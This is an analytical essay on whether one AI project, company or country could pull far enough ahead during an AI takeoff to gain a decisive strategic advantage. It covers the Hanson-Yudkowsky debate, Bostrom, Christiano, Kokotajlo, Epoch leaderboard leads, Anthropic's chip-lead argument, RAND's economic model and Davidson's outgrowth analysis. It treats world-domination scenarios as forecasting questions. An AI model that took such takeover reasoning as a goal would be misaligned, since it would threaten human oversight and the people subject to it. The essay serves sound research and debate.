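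But attackers could also use the speeds that make settlement possible. Each kilogram of an object travelling at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 28 megatons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If an attacker launched the object from 10 light years away, the light from the launch would reach the defender only about 13 months before the object did. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about five weeks. The object could come from any direction and would be small and hard to intercept.

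Retaliation may not deter such attacks either. *Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern that Assadi discusses, argues that mutual nuclear deterrence would not carry over to space because victims might not know who had attacked them, which would give each side a reason to strike first. An attacker who destroys a planet has still not captured it, and a civilisation spread over millions of small habitats would be harder to destroy. But an attacker who wanted a star's energy might not care what happened to its planets. The balance between attack and defence is therefore very uncertain, and Assadi takes no strong view on it.

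Even perfect defence could arrive too late to prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi concedes that the settlers most obsessed with claiming stars might reach most of them first, and secure borders would preserve that outcome. If other goals barely slow settlers down, as in the earlier space probe example, the division of stars would depend much more on who launched first, and a lead of a few years on Earth could determine who owns most of the galaxy.

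## The claim that one AI project will outrun all others

A lead of a few years could decide who owns the stars only if somebody on Earth gains such a lead. Some forecasters expect one project to gain it during the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. They reason that AI systems will do more and more of the research that improves AI, so the project with the best system will improve fastest. Even a small lead would then grow until nobody could catch up. Other forecasters expect AI to speed up research almost everywhere, which would keep the leading projects close together.

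### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson debated this claim online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.) Yudkowsky thought one self-improving system could pull far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected many firms to share the gains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson as expecting AI to develop like earlier technologies, with each invention helping people make the next, as gears led to the steam engine and then to the railway.

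Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on economic growth.

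The closest real example Hanson knew was the team of computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

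Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. He emphasised "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's software helped his programmers, but they still had to think of the next improvement with the same brains. An AI that designs a better AI researcher improves the thing that thinks of improvements. Yudkowsky therefore took as his precedent the human brain, which let one species take over the world, rather than farming or industry.

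Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological contest finishes. The gap tends to be larger if past wins make the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, common standards and dependence on suppliers make it smaller. He accepted that some contests had only one winner, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily.

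The two disagreed most about how much one team could gain from a single discovery. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson describing the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with very few resources finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture. Later progress fits Hanson's view better. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, most gains in AI performance have come from using more computing power, which a small team cannot afford. The claim that one project will outrun all others is now more plausible for companies or countries that already control a large share of the world's computing power.

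Hanson and Yudkowsky may also have been describing different periods. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* pointed out that Hanson was discussing the period after people created ems, while Yudkowsky was discussing the period around a much larger leap in intelligence. If these events were far apart, many firms could compete for a long time before one dominated.

### Takeoff time and the gap between projects

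In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared how long a takeoff might last with how far the second project might trail the first. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. To gauge the gap between projects, he looked at how long countries had taken to match one another's nuclear weapons and rockets, which was often several years.

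If a takeoff lasts a few days and the second project is months behind, the first will finish before the second begins. If it lasts for decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce either result. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and he expected a singleton to emerge unless the projects collaborated extensively beforehand.

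Hanson objected that a small project could overtake the world this way only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Better software might well help people write better software, but it would help people outside the project too. Bostrom's comparison also does not show what the first project would do with its time without a rival. The United States had no nuclear rival for four years and still did not gain lasting control.

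### What a three-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on when the follower speeds up. For example, one of two equally good AI projects might be three months ahead. When a project reaches a certain level, its AI takes over much of the research and speeds it up tenfold. The leader reaches that level three months before its rival, and in those three months it makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months.

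If both projects instead speed up on the same day, perhaps because the leader sells access to its AI or a spy steals it, the lead shrinks from three months to about nine days. The rival has the same amount of progress to make up, but it now works faster.

| | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old speed | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speeds up | 3 | 3 months |
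| Leader sped up three months ago, rival speeds up now | 30 | 3 months |
| Leader sped up three months ago, rival never does | 30 | 30 months |
| Both speed up on the same day | 3 | 9 days |

If the rival speeds up when it reaches the level at which the leader did, the leader's advantage is ten times larger than before, but the rival is still only three months behind. However strong the feedback was, the rival would reach every point three months after the leader, as long as both projects followed the same path at the same pace.

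Stronger feedback does affect how far the leader can get in three months. If a project's research output doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies the leader's output, compared with its rival's, by

2^(*L*/*D*).

A three-month lead gives the leader about 1.2 times its rival's output if output doubles every year, 8 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week. This is why the speed of takeoff matters so much in Bostrom's argument.

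But even a ratio of 8,000 might not last. If the technology has limits, the leader will slow down as it approaches them, and its rival will arrive three months later with almost the same abilities. To stay ahead permanently, the leader has to use its temporary advantage to stop the rival from finishing.

### A gradual takeoff

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that the world would see such a takeoff coming. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already transform the economy and provide almost as much military power as AGI. Whoever then built AGI would face rivals with systems nearly as good.

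Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown.

His argument is less convincing for technologies that work only above a sharp threshold. An atomic bomb with slightly too little nuclear material for a chain reaction does not explode at all. AI research could have such a threshold if AI systems were of limited use until they could do every step without human help.

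Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could gain a decisive lead even in a gradual takeoff. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, though it might never use that ability, out of caution or because its leaders thought doing so was wrong.

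Kokotajlo based this on military history. He believed that several times in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect as a 30-year lead did.

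Kokotajlo thought an AI project could build up such a lead because its research would speed up far more than leaks and spying would. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. A company has fewer secrets to protect than a whole economy, and it would have to protect them for only a few years, while investors or a government funded it. Its rivals could pool their research, but he expected this to be hard because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

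The historical comparison is the weakest part of this argument. A power that could defeat the armies of 1910 might still have failed to govern the world of 1910, as Qin's rapid collapse after its conquests suggests. Kokotajlo also makes an arithmetic slip. In his example, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times the speed it was then.

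### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Hanson objected that one project could outrun all others only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replied that the project could use all the ideas others published while keeping its own secret. Suppose the leading project produces two of the world's 100 useful ideas each month. After a year, it has 1,200 new ideas and everyone else has 1,176, so it is ahead despite doing only 2% of the research.

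But the others will need only about a week to find another 24 ideas. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. If public research provides most of the acceleration, like a strong wind pushing both cars, the second car needs less and less time to cover the distance between them.

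In that case, keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large share of that progress.

Extending the example shows how much this share matters. If the leader does a share *s* of the world's research and hides all of it for *T* months, while its rivals share everything with one another, it ends up ahead by

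*T* × *s*/(1 − *s*) months.

A project with a 2% share that hides its work for a year gets about a week ahead. With a 30% share it gets about five months ahead, and with a 50% share it gets a full year ahead. These figures assume that research moves at a constant pace. If everyone's research then became ten times faster, the five-month lead would shrink to about two weeks.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the most important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the comments on his review, he tentatively predicted that such an advantage was more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology.

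Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. One commenter proposed an upper limit, arguing that an AI with resources worth more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone. But a company might not need to fight, and Kokotajlo imagines one taking over the American government through lobbying and activism that its technology makes more effective. Christiano doubted that a company could gain a decisive advantage, but agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

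### How long leads last

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each AI model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the top position. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

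A seven-week lead is small unless progress becomes extremely fast. By the earlier formula, a project with that lead would have eight times its rival's research output only if output doubled about every 16 days.

But Epoch's figures are for individual models, and the model that takes the lead often comes from the same company as the one it replaces. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it in December to the company's own o1, so OpenAI led for 194 days altogether. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also had the top model from December 2025 until the data end in June 2026.

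In a contest between companies, the time a rival takes to match the leader's best model is a more useful measure. The scores give a rough estimate of that time for three recent OpenAI models. Anthropic was the first rival to match or nearly match each of them.

| OpenAI model | Release date | Score | Anthropic model | Score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 56 |
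| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 47 |

OpenAI held the top position for more than six months, but its lead over its nearest competitor was about seven to 12 weeks. It stayed in front by releasing a new model before or just as its rival caught up with the previous one.

Small differences in score are unreliable. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 158 to 170, which covers nearly all of the range for Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch had ranked Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch later scored it slightly below.

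The scores also cover few unreleased models. If a company kept its best system for its own researchers, as Kokotajlo expects leading companies to do, its lead would look smaller than it was.

Slower followers are months behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, up from three months in an Epoch analysis from October 2025. The small increase could be the start of a trend or just the result of when companies released their models.

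The gap between countries seems to be a little longer. Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it fits Anthropic's estimate that American systems are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Short leads do not rule out a strong feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because two projects could accelerate together and stay seven weeks apart. But if AI were already making this research much faster, the best scores should be rising faster too.

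Epoch's index rose by 7.3 points between o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), or about 11 points a year. It rose by another 11.3 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), or about 16 points a year. Part of the second rise comes from comparing an ordinary model with a "Pro" version, which does more computation for each answer. With the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, the rate is about 12 points a year.

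The pace therefore did not double over this period, and it may hardly have changed. But this test is crude, because a point on the index is not a fixed amount of research. Improvements may also be getting harder to find, in which case AI could be helping researchers a lot while progress only stays steady. Companies were also buying much more computing power, so even a clear acceleration would not have shown that AI caused it.

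For one project to outrun the others, its AI also has to help it more than other AI systems help its rivals. Selling access to the AI makes this harder. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers use American models in their own AI research. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technology writer Ramez Naam adds that no AI company has yet shown that a lead in capabilities, market share or usage helps it make faster progress.

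Anthropic expects computing power to provide that link. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, which should help it find better algorithms, and more copies of an AI that does research. The second advantage will grow as AI systems do more of the work. If Anthropic is right, we should look for feedback in the gap between developers with many chips and those with few, and we would learn little about it from leads among well-funded American companies.

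### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic applies this argument to the United States and China. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to talented researchers, but also to smuggled chips, data centres in other countries and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

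Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed off Chinese developers' access to American chips and models. In its optimistic scenario for 2028, American models are that far ahead and their lead is growing, so China does not match their latest abilities until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese developers keep their access and stay only a few months behind.

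Anthropic uses "lock in" in a much weaker sense than people debating the long-run future do. At least in this paper, the company expects competition to continue even though it argues for a large national lead, and it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

The lead could nevertheless become very valuable during a takeoff. If American research ran ten times faster for 12 to 24 months and Chinese research did not speed up, the United States would make 10 to 20 years of progress at the old pace. That is below Kokotajlo's 30-year standard, but not by much, and research might speed up more than tenfold.

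If both countries drew on the same research, it would be difficult to lengthen a lead from several months to a year or two while progress accelerates. Anthropic's proposals would reduce this sharing, the main reason Kokotajlo gave for expecting leads to shrink. But Chinese developers could still use published research and make their own discoveries. Anthropic's estimate also calls for caution because the company has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

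Naam expects a world with many competing AI systems and sees no lasting advantage for any country. Using data from March 2026, he counts 14 changes of the most capable model in the 12 months before his post, with the lead passing among four companies. This is about twice the rate in Epoch's data, probably because the two use different measures. He also estimates that open models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so people in almost any country can soon download a model close to the best available.

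Naam does not expect the usual causes of monopoly to change this. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but he sees no similar effect tying users to one AI company. The price of using AI models has also fallen sharply, which suggests that the leading companies have little power to exploit their position.

Naam and Anthropic disagree about what will drive future progress. Anthropic emphasises computing power, which governments can restrict. Naam thinks superintelligence will require new algorithms, and a country with fewer chips might find those first. If he is right, a lead in chips matters less, but competitors won't necessarily stay evenly matched. Hanson's list implies that the winner of a contest tends to be further ahead when success depends on a few crucial ideas, so a company that found such an idea and kept it secret could gain far more than it would from many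 small improvements.

Both forecasts could come true at different levels. American companies might stay within a few weeks of each other but a year or two ahead of China. No single company would then have a decisive lead, but the American government might have one if it could direct all of the companies at once.

### Why a close race is weak evidence

Most people who expect one AI project to win think its lead will become decisive only after AI takes over most AI research. They expect a close race until then, so today's short leads don't show that no project will pull away.

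Christiano says he disagrees with people who expect a fast takeoff mainly about what the world will look like before superintelligence arrives. He expects weaker AI systems to have already transformed it, whereas he thinks they imagine a fairly ordinary world in which somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. A leaderboard that changes every few weeks is compatible with either view.

A race this close should change a forecast only a little. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster would give a 90% chance of seeing leads this short if competition is going to last, and a 75% chance if one project will eventually pull away. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these chances, 1.2, so someone who started at 50% for lasting competition should move only to about 55%. The factor will be close to 1 for anyone who expects short leads at this stage under either view.

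The race so far is strong evidence against some versions of the claim. Forecasters who expected OpenAI to stay a year ahead of everyone with GPT-4 were wrong, as were those who expected each company's lead to grow steadily once it had the best model.

Tracking leads while research speeds up would provide better evidence. If the pace of progress doubled mainly because of shared ideas and tools, rivals should need about half as long to match each new model, perhaps four weeks instead of seven or eight. If they still needed seven or eight weeks, each project would probably be getting most of its extra speed from its own AI, and the leader's advantage in capability would be growing even though its lead in time stayed the same. Researchers could measure this only if companies kept releasing their best models or let outsiders test unreleased ones.

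## RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Comparing AI models shows who has the best technology, but a country also needs chips, factories and power plants to put that technology to work. The economist Tobias Sytsma built a mathematical model for RAND of how these advantages could reinforce one another. He wanted to know when a head start in AGI fades and when it becomes a decisive economic advantage, growing until the follower can no longer catch up.

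### Two economies and the gaps between them

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be one country or a group of allies. Both produce a single good, and AI can do any work that people do. Output per person in either economy is

*k*^*α* × [*X*(1 + *ηA*)]^(1 − *α*).

Here *k* is capital per person, *X* is the quality of the economy's technology, *A* is the number of AI workers per person, and *η* is how much an AI worker produces compared with a person. The exponent *α* is capital's share of income. The model adds AI labour to human labour, so if *η* is 1, an economy with nine AI workers per person has ten times as much labour as one with none.

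Sytsma follows the gaps between the two economies. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 1 means that the leader has about 2.7 times as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. There are gaps in technology (*T*), deployment (*D*, which compares the two values of 1 + *ηA*), hardware (*H*), capital per person (*K*) and income per person (*Y*). Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

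*Y* = *αK* + (1 − *α*)(*T* + *D*).

Three more equations describe how fast the gaps change, per year:

change in *T* = *φ* + *aT* + *βE*

change in *D* = *ξ* + *ρT* + *bD* − *τ* × max(*D* − *H*, 0)

change in *H* = *ψ* + *μY* + *cH*

*E* is the deployment gap that hardware can support, which is the smaller of *D* and *H*. The term with max, meaning the larger of the two numbers in brackets, slows deployment when the leader lacks the hardware for it. The table defines the other symbols and gives the values that Sytsma used in his simulations. (He writes *a*, *b* and *c* as *λ* with subscripts.)

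| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | Leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| *a* | Rate at which the technology gap grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *b* | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *c* | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
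| *ρ* | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *η* | Output of an AI worker relative to a person | 1 to 16 |
| *α* | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| *δ* | Share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |

Sytsma based some of these ranges on data. For example, he took *b* from the spread of smartphones and *c* from how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He found no precedent for *β* and *ρ*, so he tried values ranging from no effect to a very strong one.

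The model has four cases, because capital can adjust quickly or slowly and hardware can be plentiful or scarce enough to limit deployment. If capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both economies, investment immediately follows productivity, so the capital gap *K* and the income gap *Y* both equal *T* + *D*. If capital adjusts slowly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at a rate of *δ*(*Y* − *K*) per year. When scarce hardware limits deployment, *H* replaces *D* in the income equation.

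### When a lead sustains itself

The simplest case has fast capital and plentiful hardware. Once the head starts have ended, only two equations matter:

change in *T* = *aT* + *βD*

change in *D* = *ρT* + *bD*

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both negative, so either gap would close if the other were zero. A deployment gap of 1 adds *β* to the technology gap each year. The technology gap stops growing when imitation removes as much as deployment adds, which happens when *T* = *β*/(−*a*). By the same reasoning, a technology gap of that size can sustain a deployment gap of *βρ*/(*ab*). If this is more than the 1 we started with, both gaps keep growing. If it is less, they shrink. The leader therefore pulls away when

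*βρ* > *ab*.

If *a* is positive, the technology gap is self-reinforcing and the leader's advantage keeps growing, regardless of the other values in the table. Sytsma uses a positive *a* to represent an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it.

Two of his illustrative examples fall on opposite sides of the condition. In the one he calls a scaling wall, *a* and *b* are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1, so *βρ* is 0.005, which is less than *ab* at 0.0625. If the technology and deployment gaps both start at 0.5, the leader's income falls from 2.7 times the follower's to about 1.2 times after ten years.

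In the other example, the development flywheel, *a* and *b* are −0.2 while *β* and *ρ* are 0.9, so *βρ* is 0.81 and *ab* is only 0.04. There is no intelligence explosion, but from the same starting point both gaps still grow at 70% a year. The leader's income is more than seven times the follower's after one year and 100 times after a little over two.

It could grow that fast only with unlimited hardware. When hardware is scarce, the leader has to earn money, spend it on chips and data centres, and then use those to improve its AI. Working through this loop in the same way gives a different condition:

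*βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*).

The flywheel example also passes this test, but its gaps eventually grow at only about 15% a year. In a third example, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, scarce hardware changes the outcome. This example sets *a*, *b* and *c* each to −0.15, *β* to 0.2, *ρ* to 0.4 and *μ* to 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the leader pulls away, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the gap slowly closes, because 0.01 is less than 0.015.

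| If *a* is negative | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Leader pulls away if *βρ* > *ab* | Leader pulls away if *βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*) |
| Slow capital | Same condition, but income responds later | Same condition, but income responds later |

Sytsma considers the case with slow capital and scarce hardware too complicated for a simple rule. But when *a* is negative, his equations reduce to the same inequality as with fast capital. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but it does not make a growing gap shrink.

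### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every uncertain value at random from its range. The head starts lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded.

He paid most attention to runs he labels "DEA-100", in which the gap keeps widening and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio. At that ratio, if their populations were equal and the leader spent 10% of its output on AI hardware, its yearly hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output. The exact threshold matters little, because lowering it to 50 times adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

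| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100 times | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
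| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The leader gained a decisive economic advantage in about 79% of the 4,000 runs, including the 51% that reached DEA-100. In the other 28%, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, so "decisive" is a strong word for those runs. A longer head start hardly affected whether the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps more common.

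Of the 2,024 runs that reached DEA-100, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *a*. Another 80 relied on the loop from income to hardware, and only two on the flywheel between technology and deployment. When *a* is negative, about 86% of random draws from Sytsma's ranges satisfy the flywheel condition, *βρ* > *ab*, but the flywheel rarely produces a 100-fold gap because deployment soon runs out of hardware.

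Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. Runs without one usually took longer, which would give a follower more time to respond.

### What the follower could do

Sytsma reran the DEA-100 cases with the follower intervening once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware construction. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to discourage other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

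| Policy | Intelligence explosion | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. If the follower acted earlier, strong denial prevented about 25% of the DEA-100 outcomes that involved an intelligence explosion.

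Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than those without one. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and even at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. But these success rates come from only about 80 runs.

The poor results against intelligence explosions also depend on how large an intervention Sytsma allowed. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06. Positive values of *a* run up to 0.5, so this would make *a* negative in only about 12% of the draws where it starts out positive. A policy that stopped the leader's AI research for a year would have a much larger effect.

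A country with a fifth of its rival's income would probably also struggle to impose denial. The poorer country would need to control something the leader could not easily replace, such as the machines that make advanced chips, and the leader might retaliate.

### Why half of the runs is not a 50% chance

RAND found an extreme gap in 51% of the runs, but this is not the probability of an extreme gap, because it depends on how often Sytsma tried each set of assumptions. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs had an intelligence explosion before he considered any evidence about whether one is likely.

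A forecaster can partly correct for this. About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive *a* reached DEA-100, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 other runs. Someone who accepts everything else in the model should therefore put the probability of a 100-fold gap at about 13% if they give an intelligence explosion a 10% chance, and at about 70% if they give it a 90% chance.

The top of the range for *a* is a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 per year on a logarithmic scale, and assumed that automating research would quadruple that rate, an increase of 3 × 1.4. He also assumed that software accounts for half of technology quality and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up, so the top of the range is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the top would be about 0.2, and only about 41% of the draws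 would be positive.

A more basic problem is that this calculation estimates how fast the leader would pull ahead each year, while *a* measures how much faster the leader pulls ahead for each unit of existing lead. The two are equal only when the technology gap is exactly 1. As the gap grows beyond 1, the leader's speed advantage in the model keeps growing too, which the estimate of faster research does not justify.

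Other assumptions also affect the result:

- **AI replaces human labour perfectly.** If some essential jobs still needed people, adding more AI would raise output less. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that this could change the timing of a decisive advantage but would not rule one out.
- **The parameters never change.** A follower with 1% of its rival's income has far more to copy than one with 90%, so it might catch up faster as it falls further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap would then stop growing at some point, though it could still be very large.
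- **The economies do not trade goods or services.** The model includes imitation only as a fixed rate. If the leader sold AI services abroad, the follower could become richer and learn from them.
- **Nobody loses control of AI.** The model assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. It also leaves out alliances and war.

The stability conditions are more useful than the percentages because they show what to measure. To learn whether a lead will last, we should measure how quickly rivals copy the leader, how much widespread use improves the leader's AI, and how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware.

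### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson of Forethought examines a simpler route to dominance in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country might become so much larger than all others that it could dominate them without attacking anyone. He calls the analysis speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Davidson's argument relies on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. AGI and capable robots would let a country turn extra output into extra workers, which would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

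In his charts, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has, after *t* years, an output of

*Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is a constant that sets the speed. This makes a country's growth rate proportional to its output. Suppose two countries that do not trade start with outputs of 60 and 40, and the larger one grows at 3% a year. The smaller one then grows at 2%. The larger country starts 1.5 times as big as the other, but after 30 years it is six times as big, and after 33 years 51 times. A few months later the formula gives it infinite output, so it can only describe the period before growth meets physical limits.

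Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large as that of the United States and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks an AI leader might come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Since eight times 25% would be 200%, he seems to mean that the ratio of American output to everyone else's would rise eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. But Britain started with a small share and never came close to half, so it is a weak precedent for a country passing that mark, which is the most important part of his argument. The United States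 and its allies together already produce more than half.

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on others for some goods. For example, no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade could cut every country's output to a third. He thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss, separate its economy gradually, or get better terms by threatening to stop trading.

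### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection to his argument. AI can do research and planning, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by selling their services abroad. They might help German companies build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany.

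To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales and make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo repeats his argument that imitation would speed up less than progress. Human engineers abroad, he says, would still need months or years to take apart and copy a leader's products, which would be obsolete by then.

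Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI to help them. He accepted that a rival six months behind might not catch up during an extremely fast takeoff. But he argued that AI software would eventually improve more slowly, and rivals would then get systems about as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots took many more years, rivals could still compete. Kokotajlo expects the leader to own most of the useful machinery before rivals' AI catches up. That might require the stock of machinery to double in less than three months, and Davidson is unsure whether it could.

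Davidson's example of a single company outgrowing the rest of the world shows how fast physical capital would have to grow. The company starts with $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that soon after AGI, doubling would take about a year. He later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because its AI could improve a great deal before the nine months began, but he would still bet against the company succeeding.

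Davidson and Sytsma both find that imitation could stop a leader from pulling away, but only Davidson asks which companies and governments would allow it, and why.

### Economic dominance and political control

RAND states that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent and does not mean the leader can force others to obey. Davidson originally went further and treated economic growth as a possible path to world domination, though he set aside how other countries might respond militarily.

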